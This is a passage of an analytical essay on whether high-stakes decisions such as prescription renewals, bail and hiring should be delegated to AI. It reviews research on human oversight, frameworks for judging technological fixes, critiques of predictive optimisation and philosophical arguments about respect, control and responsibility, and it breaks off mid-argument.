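# Should high-stakes judgements be handed from people to AI? How to decide, and whether the trend is healthy

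## What it means to hand a judgement to AI, and why people disagree about it

Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, lenders, carmakers and armies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that people used to make alone. An AI system may estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, flag a benefit claim as suspect, approve a loan or brake a car. Some systems only inform the person in charge, while others make the decision themselves. Supporters expect fewer mistakes, shorter queues and more even treatment. Critics doubt that software can weigh what matters in a person's life and worry that nobody will be held responsible for the result.

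Delegation means letting an AI system do some or all of the judging that a person used to do, whoever signs the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), uses a narrower definition that also requires a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That definition suits someone designing a good handover, but it would exclude many real ones, in which software takes over the judging while a doctor or an official remains accountable.

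A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty, income or safety and is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues likewise separate criticality (how bad a failure would be) from reversibility, and add verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to check whether the result is right). Legal definitions tend to depend only on the size of the effect. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, quotes the US government's definition, under which a use of AI is "high impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on areas such as civil rights, credit, employment or health.

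### One prescription, three forms of delegation

Suppose a patient who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure is running out, and someone has to decide whether to renew the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written for a state pilot of AI renewals, says a well-informed decision might draw on recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a discharge note showing that a hospital stopped the drug. A pharmacy's dispensing record does not reliably include any of this. The memorandum also acknowledges that in ordinary practice, renewals are often decided with less information than this. Clinicians covering for a colleague work through queues of requests and give each one limited review, and most US states let a pharmacist extend a supply when the prescriber cannot be reached.

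In advisory use, the software reads the patient's record and answers, and recommends renewal or refusal. A doctor then approves or rejects each request.

In triage, the software settles routine requests or marks them for a quick look, and passes the rest to a doctor. For the blood thinner apixaban, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants screening questions before every refill about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers that interact with the drug, and planned surgery. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. Deciding that a patient does not need a doctor is a medical judgement, though it is easy to mistake for clerical work. If the patient fails to mention a symptom, a doctor may never see the case.

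In autonomous use, the renewal goes to the pharmacy without anyone approving it first. A doctor may still review it afterwards, and such reviews can reveal a pattern of errors, but by then the patient may have taken the tablets.

### Who signs and who decides

These three forms describe the official arrangement, which can differ from the real one. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. A doctor who faces a long list of requests, each with "renew" already selected, is in the same position as those managers. Doctors approve every renewal in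 the first phase of the Utah pilot, but the company's co-founder said of that phase that "the AI is still doing all the work", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Workplace habits can have the same effect. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), one worker described the AI's recommendation as "the starting point", and in some workplaces workers had to justify departing from the system's output but not following it.

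Courts and regulators have begun to consider what determines a decision, not just who signs it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling rested on a factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

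Kupor, who directs the US government's personnel office, applies a similar test to federal hiring and calls it "functional, not formal". If an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's, without a check against the application, the AI's output counts as a principal basis for the decision. Kupor sets this standard even though his memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI. Under the California privacy agency's rules, human involvement is real only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025).

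A person who often agrees with an AI may still be judging for themselves, since they may both be right. Cases where the AI is wrong give better evidence of whether the person is still judging.

Park adds the vendor to the arrangement. Vendors fine-tune their models towards chosen values, a process called alignment, and customers cannot undo it by rewording their instructions. In Park's model, this training limits how far the system can move from its default answer. If the system favours one option with probability p, bringing it to an even split requires a shift of at least ½ ln(½ ÷ p) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p)), measured in nats, a unit of information. That is 0.51 nats when p is 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Park then compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment on invented business dilemmas. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when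 the circumstances justified it. Buyers want some of this resistance, because the same training blocks harmful advice. But a bank or hospital that buys such a system also takes on priorities that it did not set and may not be able to see.

### How much people already delegate

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what kinds of work people bring to a chatbot, based on 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Its headline figures need careful reading. The Stanford team wrote the questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and the team received the totals without ever seeing the conversations.

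In Anthropic (2026), about 37% of Claude conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks. Anthropic's summary overstates this as "over half of Claude conversations". The study sorted tasks into four tiers: ephemeral (20%), operational (24%), consequential (44%) and high-stakes (12%). The top two tiers add up to 56%, but these shares exclude the 34% of conversations that contained no actionable task. A separate screen in the same study is consistent with this. It flagged 7.8% of all conversations as high-stakes, and 12% of the remaining 66% is 7.9%.

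"Consequential" is also a low bar. It covers tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo, or have a large financial or operational impact inside an organisation. Examples in the labelling instructions include a client email that needs careful wording and a quarterly report to management. One of the study's sample annotations applies the label to a school presentation on the Rohingya crisis. The top tier, which includes regulatory filings and contracts that carry legal liability, is closer to what people usually mean by a high-stakes decision. Even in that tier, the person may have wanted only a draft and made the judgement themselves.

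Shao and colleagues report that people kept the lead in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18.2%. But their definition of human-led is loose, because it counts any conversation in which the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A conversation in which someone describes their symptoms and accepts the AI's verdict would count as human-led, so the low AI-led share for personal medical guidance, 4.9%, is weak evidence about who made the judgement.

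People substantially reworked the AI's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they asked for explanations more often (21%, compared with 11%). Shao and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of close scrutiny in their results, but they say in their conclusion that it might mean weaker oversight "precisely where it matters most". The totals are consistent with both interpretations.

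The labels are rough. For each question, the team compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. Agreement was 56% at first, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100% on those same conversations. The sample also excludes business customers, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) confirms, so a lender's or hospital's own system would not appear in it. It also excludes coding agents, which work for longer without instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical session with a coding agent, people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The Stanford figures show that people readily bring serious work to a chatbot, but they are poor evidence of how often institutions let AI decide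 about other people.

### The case for delegation and the case against

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), legal scholars Solove and Matsumi gave names to the two main arguments for delegating judgements to AI and argued against both.

The "Awful Human" argument starts from how badly people decide. They are biased and slow, and they draw on limited experience. The law professor Cass Sunstein adds "noise", the unwanted variation that gives similar cases different outcomes. An algorithm, on this view, treats like cases alike. (That holds for a fixed scoring formula. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.)

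The "Better Together" argument is that people should keep making the judgement but use a machine as well, because more information is better than less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, because it gave the judge "more complete information".

Solove and Matsumi dispute the first argument. They say machines give more weight to what is easy to count, so handing over a decision changes what the decision is about. An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but not how much that chance should count in the sentence, which depends on what punishment is for. There is also no correct answer to check the sentence against, because the sentence itself affects whether the person reoffends. They add that inconsistent people do more scattered harm than a biased algorithm, which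 applies its bias to everyone.

Solove and Matsumi reply to "Better Together" that people supervise machines badly. Reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and they give extra weight to whatever factors the algorithm emphasises. Warnings may not help: Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave participants the cautions about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court had required and found no significant effect on their decisions. Reviewers also face outside pressure to accept the machine's output, because overriding it takes effort and invites suspicion.

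Some of these objections are stronger than others today. The objection about countable data applies more to scoring tools like COMPAS than to current language models, which can read a letter or a social worker's notes. The objection about values holds however capable the system becomes, because a better forecast of reoffending doesn't settle what a sentence should achieve. The defence of human inconsistency seems the weakest part of the essay. An erratic judge spares some defendants and harms others by luck, and a consistent fault is at least easier to find and correct.

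Solove and Matsumi confine their case to decisions about people and agree that landing a plane calls for accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between these two kinds of decision. A test can show whether people or machines do better when there is a right answer that someone can later observe, but it can settle only part of the question when people dispute the aims.

There are other reasons to worry even if the AI decides well. People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to do it unaided, a risk that Shao and colleagues also raise. It can become unclear who is responsible for a mistake, because the doctor can blame the software and the vendor can blame the doctor. A fault in a widely used model recurs wherever the same kind of case comes up, so it can harm far more patients than one clinician's blind spot. And an organisation that has let its reviewers go depends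 on its vendor's prices, updates and built-in priorities.

Someone deciding on a particular handover, whether a clinic with a backlog of renewals or a ministry with a backlog of claims, has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Would better or faster judging cure the problem, or does it come from something else, such as too few doctors or a badly drawn rule?
2. Should a person make this judgement even if an AI system would make it more accurately?
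3. How well do the people now doing the job perform, on the same cases and outcomes as the AI?
4. Do people working with the AI decide better than either would alone?
5. What happens to their skill after months or years of relying on it?
6. Do the benefits outweigh the new problems, including those that fall on people outside the organisation?
7. Can the handover go in stages, and who has the power to reverse it?
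8. If many organisations each decide to go ahead, is the combined result one that a society should want?

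## Checking whether the problem suits a technical solution

A clinic whose patients keep running out of tablets may need faster renewals. But it may also need cheaper drugs or another doctor, and then an AI system that renews prescriptions perfectly will leave most of the problem unsolved. Technology policy researchers were arguing about this kind of mistake decades before anyone could buy such a system.

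### Weinberg's technological fix

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, urged the US government to look for technological fixes. Such a fix either removes a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes or makes the problem easier to solve. He reasoned that social problems arise because many individuals behave badly, and that persuading each of them is slow, while a technical project requires far fewer people to make decisions. For example, if people insist on driving drunk, engineers can build cars that prevent injuries even in a severe accident.

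Weinberg was more open about the weaknesses of technological fixes than his reputation suggests. He wrote that they tend "to replace one social problem with another", and that technology can buy time for social reform but never take its place. He also noticed that having a solution available affects what people regard as a problem. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if they had not had nuclear power. Hospital managers who have just watched a good demonstration of an AI product can similarly start to see something as a problem because the product offers to solve it.

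His critics object that a fix narrows a social problem to its technical part. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reports that Weinberg told a colleague the "neat trick" was to convert social problems into technological ones. The conversion can lose the problem. In August 1965 there were six days of riots in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Weinberg observed that riots usually happened in hot weather, and wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to propose air conditioners for slum dwellers. Police brutality had set off the riots, according to Technology and Society's *Book Review* of Johnston's later book. Cooler flats might even have calmed people, but they would have left the policing as it was. (By the end of 1966 Weinberg was calling the idea "really fanciful".)

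This criticism doesn't apply to every technical fix. Johnston also describes American streetcars whose passengers kept falling from crowded running boards. Laws, policing and public education had failed to stop the injuries, so engineers built cars with closing doors and retracting steps. They don't seem to have missed a deeper cure. But it is hard to tell, before spending the money, whether a proposed fix will miss one, as the air conditioners did.

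### Three rules for telling them apart

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed a way to do this in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), a short article in Nature:

1. The technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. Its effects must be "assessable using relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
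3. Research and development has the best chance of making a decisive difference to a social problem if it concentrates on improving "a standardized technical core that already exists".

ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* contrasts vaccination with teaching children to read. The experts argue that a vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a health system they call "notoriously dysfunctional". Its benefit is hard to dispute, so doctors, parents, schools and insurers can coordinate, although some people have always opposed vaccines. The vaccine also gives researchers a definite thing to improve, and people first developed it through trial and folk wisdom more than two centuries ago.

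Teaching children to read, Sarewitz and Nelson's standard example of a problem that resists fixing, fails all three rules. The best approach depends heavily on the setting, and no method has won lasting acceptance. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. What researchers learn about reading has to pass through teacher training, incentives and the organisation of schools before it helps a child, and it can get lost at each step. Yet Weinberg had included elementary teaching in his 1966 list of promising problems, hoping that cheap computers could improve it "without having first to improve our elementary teachers".

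Sarewitz and Nelson accepted that research on such problems could continue, but they wanted its sponsors to present it as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. Such exploration is no use to a ministry that hopes an AI system will clear its backlog of claims by next year.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, turn the rules into a screening procedure. They point out that progress is possible without meeting the rules, since Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard design to improve, and that a technology that meets all three rules can still fail. They therefore use the rules to exclude unpromising routes, and recommend pursuing several of the remaining ones in parallel.

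Experts score each option on each rule from 0 to 1. The person deciding takes the average or the most common score, p, and converts it into a degree of confidence, g(p). For a cautious person Almudi and colleagues suggest

g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

which gives 0.10 for a low score (p = 0.2), 0.50 for a medium one (0.5) and 0.90 for a high one (0.8). For someone desperate to try something new they suggest a curve that rises faster at the start. With equal weights, the overall result is the cube root of the three confidences multiplied together:

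F = [g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a zero on any rule makes the result zero. An average would let a superb piece of engineering score well even if it had nothing to do with the problem. This veto is hard to reconcile with the admission that the rules are not necessary conditions, since it might have rejected Volta's battery. Options that reach a chosen cutoff, 0.5 in the examples, go forward.

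Almudi and colleagues tried the procedure on nineteenth-century dyes and large-scale energy storage. Synthetic dyes scored 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18. Batteries ranked first of five storage options but only just reached the cutoff, because they believed that batteries of the required size were physically unfeasible. Large battery plants now supply power grids, so the ranking has held up better than the borderline score. Sarewitz and Nelson's own attempt at climate policy seems to have held up less well. They recommended concentrating research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy, but solar power has since become cheap and common while air capture remains marginal. Yet a solar panel arguably satisfies all three rules. The answer depends on whether one scores the panel or the whole politics of energy, which is a matter of judgement.

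Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca (2022), in *Sarewitz-Nelson rules (for innovative choice and technology policy)*, call the rules and their formal version "a fundamental instrument for corporate choice". Two worked examples, including one whose outcome was already known, are weak support for that claim. The procedure seems most useful for making people write down why they expect a technology to help, so that others can dispute a specific number.

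### The case against predictive optimisation

Sarewitz and Nelson wrote about technology in general. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined one use of AI that courts, employers and welfare agencies have adopted widely. They used the term "predictive optimisation" for making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future outcomes.

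College admissions show what counts as predictive optimisation. A college is using it if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. A fixed minimum test score doesn't count, because it is an ordinary rule. Nor does a model trained on admissions officers' past choices, because it imitates human judgement. A model that ranks high schools doesn't count either, because it makes no decision about individuals. Predictive optimisation is appealing because officials choose an outcome and the software finds whatever predicts it, so they no longer have to argue about what the admission rule should be.

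Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 texts, including New York Times articles about algorithms, papers from a leading machine-learning conference and descriptions of prizes for predictive models. They found 47 likely examples and chose eight that were in use, well documented and widespread, and that had serious consequences for the people concerned. The eight tools predict reoffending (COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. Wang and colleagues then checked each tool for seven shortcomings.

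A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will leave, but if she is moving to another city, tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a court sets higher bail because of a risk score and so makes reoffending more likely. Researchers who favour predictive tools compare them to a weather forecast, which is all one needs to decide whether to take an umbrella, but Wang and colleagues say they have found no real application that works this way.

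Developers also have to predict something they can measure, which may differ from what they care about. Optum sells a tool that selects patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. But people with poor access to care can be very ill and still cost little.

A model can also go wrong when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for defendants awaiting trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Earlier treatment can also distort a model's predictions. One hospital model rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted because doctors had been sending them to intensive care.

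Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a tool that uses 137 inputs. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well. In medicine, the software company Epic advertised a sepsis predictor with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested it in 2021 found 0.63. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who develops the condition at higher risk than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.

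Errors also fall unequally on different groups, and better engineering cannot always prevent this. Suppose that, in every group, 60% of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low-risk. In a group of 1,000 where 400 people reoffend, the tool must label 500 high-risk, including 200 of the 600 who do not reoffend (33%). In a group of 1,000 where 300 reoffend, it must label 250 high-risk, including 100 of the 700 who do not reoffend (14%). A high-risk label implies the same 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive it in the first group.

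Appeals use up the savings from automation, because a person who challenges a decision needs to know what data went into it and why it came out as it did, and someone has to review the complaint. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight tools allowed for this properly.

The last shortcoming is that once a measure becomes a target, people change their behaviour to suit it and it stops measuring well (Goodhart's law). For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most of them can guess the safe answer.

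Wang and colleagues checked eight tools for seven shortcomings, which makes 56 combinations. They rate their evidence as concrete in 22 of them and as partial or circumstantial in the other 34. Of the 22, 12 concern COMPAS and the child maltreatment tool, which outsiders have studied a good deal, and none concern the life insurance tool. They attribute the gaps in evidence to company secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible. But they picked the tools for their seriousness, so the exercise can't show how often predictive optimisation fails.

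It better supports Wang and colleagues' practical conclusion about who should have to produce the evidence. They call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the agencies that use their tools should have to show how they avoid each shortcoming, and should not go ahead if they can't. Until now, critics have had to prove harm one tool at a time. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for checking a tool against these shortcomings, and would set a higher standard for governments, for decisions that people cannot escape by going elsewhere, and for burdens such as detention.

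### Do people have the same flaws?

The best reply, a version of the "Awful Human" argument, is that the people these tools replace have most of the same flaws. A judge setting bail is also making a forecast. The judge hears about arrests but not undetected crimes, never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and may be harsher on some groups. Wang and colleagues concede much of this and accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative has the same shortcomings or causes other serious harm.

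The reply is strong on three of the seven shortcomings (the choice of target, the limits of prediction and unequal errors), since replacing the software with a judge fixes none of them. It is weaker on contesting a decision. A defendant can tell a judge that the criminal record in the file belongs to someone else, but defendants have been unable to correct the information that COMPAS uses. It is also weaker on the gap between prediction and remedy, because a judge can notice that someone missed a hearing for fear of losing a day's pay.

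The reply also leaves out options other than the tool and the judge. If two inputs predict reoffending nearly as well as 137 do, a court could publish a short checklist that anybody can follow and dispute. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority by broad categories such as age and occupation instead of ranking each person by predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues argue that this let people debate the order and plan ahead.

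However, Wang and colleagues sometimes judge a tool by its errors alone. For example, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted mortality when allocating hip and knee replacements. Passing over the riskiest 10% of patients would spare 10,512 people a operation in the last year of their lives, but delay it for 38,533 who would live longer than that. Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of these decisions would be wrong. But surgeons now operate on all of these patients, including the 10,512. Which policy is better depends on how bad a delay is compared with a painful and useless operation, and on whether patients get a say.

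People have these shortcomings too, so the shortcomings alone don't make a tool unacceptable. But a developer who says that judges are worse is making a testable claim, and should have to show that the tool beats both the existing process and the simple alternatives on the same cases. Requiring the tool to be perfect would leave people exposed to harm from bad human decisions.

### Two decisions compared

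Renewing a stable prescription and predicting which defendant will reoffend are both decisions that software already helps to make. Take the three rules first.

Suppose a clinic's patients go without blood pressure tablets because doctors take too long to approve renewals. A correct renewal ends the delay, so the link between cause and effect is strong. The clinic can check whether patients received their tablets on time and whether anyone who should have stopped the drug had it renewed, and few people would dispute those criteria. Prescribing guidelines and lists of drug interactions provide a technical core, though some patients' records are less complete than others. These three points score high, high and medium, which gives 0.74 under the cautious formula.

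Suppose a county wants fewer crimes by people awaiting trial. Detention prevents crimes while it lasts, but a forecast alone does not. If the worry is missed hearings, a reminder can help without any forecast. The criteria are also disputed, because re-arrests reflect where police patrol and people disagree about which kind of unequal error is unfair. Standard risk tools exist but work poorly when moved from one place to another. Ratings of low, low and medium give a score of 0.18, the same as for natural dyes.

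The seven shortcomings give a more detailed picture. A renewal isn't strictly predictive optimisation, since the software applies medical guidance to current facts about the patient, but the same questions are still worth asking. The entries for reoffending largely follow Wang and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS.

| Shortcoming | Renewing a stable prescription | Predicting who will reoffend |
|---|---|---|
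| Prediction without a remedy | Minor: the renewal is the remedy | Serious: a forecast prevents nothing, and high bail can backfire |
| Wrong target | Moderate: past approvals show what doctors signed, which may not have been safe | Serious: arrests stand in for crimes |
| Unfamiliar cases | Serious: clinics keep different records | Serious: crime rates vary widely between places |
| Limits to prediction | Minor: most of the deciding facts already exist | Serious: some crimes happen on the spur of the moment |
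| Unequal errors | Moderate: patients with few tests on file fare worse, but a new test can help | Serious: equal false alarm rates may be mathematically impossible |
| Difficulty of contesting | Moderate: patients can query a refusal but may not notice a wrong approval | Serious: defendants cannot correct the inputs |
| Gaming | Minor for blood pressure tablets, serious for addictive drugs | Moderate: defendants can guess the safe answers |

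The answers differ most because the deciding facts about a patient already exist, while those about a defendant lie in the future. If the software has no recent kidney test for a patient, the clinic can order one, but no test can show what a defendant will do next spring. Unfamiliar cases are a problem for both applications, so even the promising one needs testing in each clinic that adopts it.

A medical tool that refused renewals to patients with a high predicted risk of dying would also be predictive optimisation, with most of the problems in the right-hand column, so being used in medicine does not explain the difference.

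The favourable result for renewals also depends on the clinic's diagnosis. If most patients go without tablets because of the price or the side effects, faster approval is only weakly linked to the problem. Changing that one score from high to low lowers the result from 0.74 to 0.36, below the cutoff, even though the software is the same. The clinic could check its diagnosis by asking patients why they go without tablets. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* also recommends consulting the people who will live with a fix long before its developers finish it, though mainly because a fix involves trade-offs between values.

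More capable AI models change some of these scores. A general language model that can read any clinic's notes comes close to being a standard technical core, and it handles untidy records better. It helps much less with the other two rules, because a better forecast doesn't settle disputes about aims, such as those in sentencing.

### Do organisations ever decline to build?

A screening test is of little use if nobody acts on a bad result. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which organisations had abandoned an AI project. The organisation had already put the system into use in 85% of these cases and stopped at the proposal stage in only 5%. Ethical concerns such as discrimination and surveillance contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon.

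Incident databases mostly record systems that have reached the public, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners. The practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, often before launch, and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have stopped. The reasons were mostly practical. Problems with data, models or evaluation came up in 14 of the 17 cases, lack of money, time or expertise in nine, and ethical concerns in three.

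Organisations sometimes decline to build a system, but few of those in the survey had a formal way of making that decision. An early check would probably have saved some of them effort. In four projects, the developers struggled to get reliable outcomes to test their predictions against, a problem that applying Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule should reveal at the start. Two of the four carried on until they were already training or evaluating a model. One practitioner warned a client that a system for reading leases might invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

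Abandonment is also not always final. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many incidents because the system came back, sometimes in another city and sometimes with one feature removed. HireVue, for example, dropped facial analysis from its hiring software and kept selling the rest. The study relied on 28 volunteers and a database built from news coverage, so it can't show what share of bad ideas organisations turn down. It does suggest that cost and missing data stop more projects before launch than doubts about whether the project is a good idea.

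In medicine, Silva (2026) argues in *When Not to Train* that researchers treat the availability of health data and computing power as reason enough to train a model, and that few of the resulting models demonstrably improve patients' health or doctors' decisions. Under Silva's framework, TRAIN-H, developers would have to answer yes to seven questions about scientific necessity, clinical relevance, cost and accountability to society before training begins. An accurate prediction that changes nobody's treatment, workload or costs would not justify training a model. Silva wants universities, funders and journals to enforce the framework.

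The framework comes from a literature review, not a trial, so we don't know whether it would stop many weak projects. It also applies before a model is trained, a stage that many hospitals will never reach. Several practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey said that buying a system was cheaper or easier than building one. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model doesn't train one, so Silva's questions belong in its decision to buy.

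## Deciding which judgements should stay with people

Some objections to delegation would remain even if the clinic had confirmed that slow renewals are its problem, or a court had found a tool that forecasts reoffending better than its judges do. These objections concern what people owe one another and who is accountable for a decision, so better accuracy may outweigh them but doesn't remove them.

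### What a judge owes a defendant

The philosopher Christine Susienka asks what would be missing if an AI system always reached the same verdict as human experts. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers decisions that are not urgent and in which the decision-maker already has duties to the person affected, as a judge has to a defendant, a doctor to a patient and citizens to one another. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

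1. Everyone is entitled to "recognition respect", a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, and the decision-maker has a duty to that person, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". That means understanding what the decision will do to this particular person and endorsing it as one's own.
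3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness, no human body and no share in human vulnerability.
4. A person who only reports the system's output doesn't do it either.
5. So handing over such a decision fails to respect the person concerned, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks delegation also harms the people who delegate. A judge who has to pass sentence in person has to keep asking whether the punishment is just, and a jury may refuse to convict under a law it finds unjust. Software that applied the law perfectly would remove these occasions for doubt. Following John Dewey, she argues that democracy depends on citizens feeling "effective responsibility" for their society, and she expects that feeling to weaken as people take part in fewer decisions. She offers little direct evidence for this prediction.

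The premise about what respect requires seems the hardest to accept, because many human decisions would fail to meet it. A clinician who covers for a colleague and renews forty prescriptions before lunch isn't considering what each tablet means in a patient's life, and few patients would feel degraded by that. If a rushed human decision is no better than one made by software, Susienka's argument supports a right to somebody's attention. That would require more than a right to a human decision, and courts and hospitals often fail to provide it now. The argument also seems to allow judges to use AI for advice, provided that they really consider each recommendation before adopting it. Susienka doubts that many judges would overrule the machine, given the pressure to conform.

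Her complaint that AI judges people by statistics is weaker. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but a 90% chance that a tumour is malignant is a good reason to operate on the patient who has it. Doctors and judges also reason from similar cases.

Susienka concedes that delegation may sometimes be the best option available, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. She also wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, as someone from a group that the courts have long mistreated might. But she wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let public debate settle which ones.

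A more familiar reason for preferring human judges is that they can explain their decisions. Cox (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that this doesn't count in their favour, because they don't give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. A judge's written reasons may be sincere and still leave out what decided the case.

### Separating facts from evaluations

Meaningful human control is control that lets a person understand, change and be responsible for what a machine does. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons. Most people who use it ask how to design the machine or where to place its human supervisor. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, thinks that they should first ask which decisions machines ought to make at all. His argument has four steps:

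1. Nobody can hold a machine morally accountable.
2. Calling someone "suspicious" expresses a view about how things ought to be as well as how they are, and it can do harm. Whoever makes such an evaluation should have good reasons for it and answer for them.
3. AI systems that use opaque methods reach their evaluations through considerations that people cannot inspect.
4. So people keep control over what matters only if they restrict these systems to descriptions, which people can check, and make the evaluations themselves.

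Image-recognition software, for example, may describe a picture as showing a man indoors with a black bag. If it labels him "dangerous" or "suspicious", it applies what philosophers call a thick evaluative term, one that combines description with approval or disapproval. Residents of a white neighbourhood who keep calling the police about a "suspicious" stranger only because he is black do him an injustice, and others can hold them to account for it. Robbins would let the software report that a person is alone and loitering, but leave a human to decide whether that is suspicious.

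In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins added a practical reason, arguing that nobody can measure how well a machine makes evaluations, so a buyer cannot know whether it works. He also argued that machines should not be in a position to change people's values, as they would be if people came to rely on them for evaluations.

The line is harder to draw than Robbins suggests. "Loitering" already implies that someone has no good reason to be there, and in some places it is an offence. His claim that AI cannot supply the considerations behind a judgement also needs updating. A current language model can produce a long defence of a verdict, and a reader can assess that defence, but it may not describe what produced the verdict.

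Even so, the distinction helps in practice. A patient's potassium level is a fact, while "safe to renew" is an evaluation, because it implies the remaining risk is worth taking. Robbins's rule therefore seems to forbid autonomous renewals. But doctors can make the evaluation in advance by specifying which test results and symptoms rule out a renewal, and let the software check whether a patient has any of them. If the software instead learns its own conditions from past approvals, no doctor has made that evaluation. Similarly, a 30% chance of reoffending is a description, though perhaps a wrong one, while "high risk" includes a view about how much danger the public should accept. A court can set the threshold for "high risk" itself instead of using the vendor's.

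Other philosophers define control in a way that doesn't reserve any particular decision for people. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law, and discusses a framework by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under this framework, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and someone involved in its design or use must understand it and be able to answer for it. A system could meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual decisions. A hospital that promises "meaningful human control" may therefore have a doctor check every case or none, so patients would need to ask whether a doctor will check theirs.

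### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, sets out his reasoning:

1. People are not responsible for actions they cannot control.
2. The manufacturers, programmers and operators of an autonomous machine cannot control its actions.
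3. So they are not responsible for those actions or their consequences.

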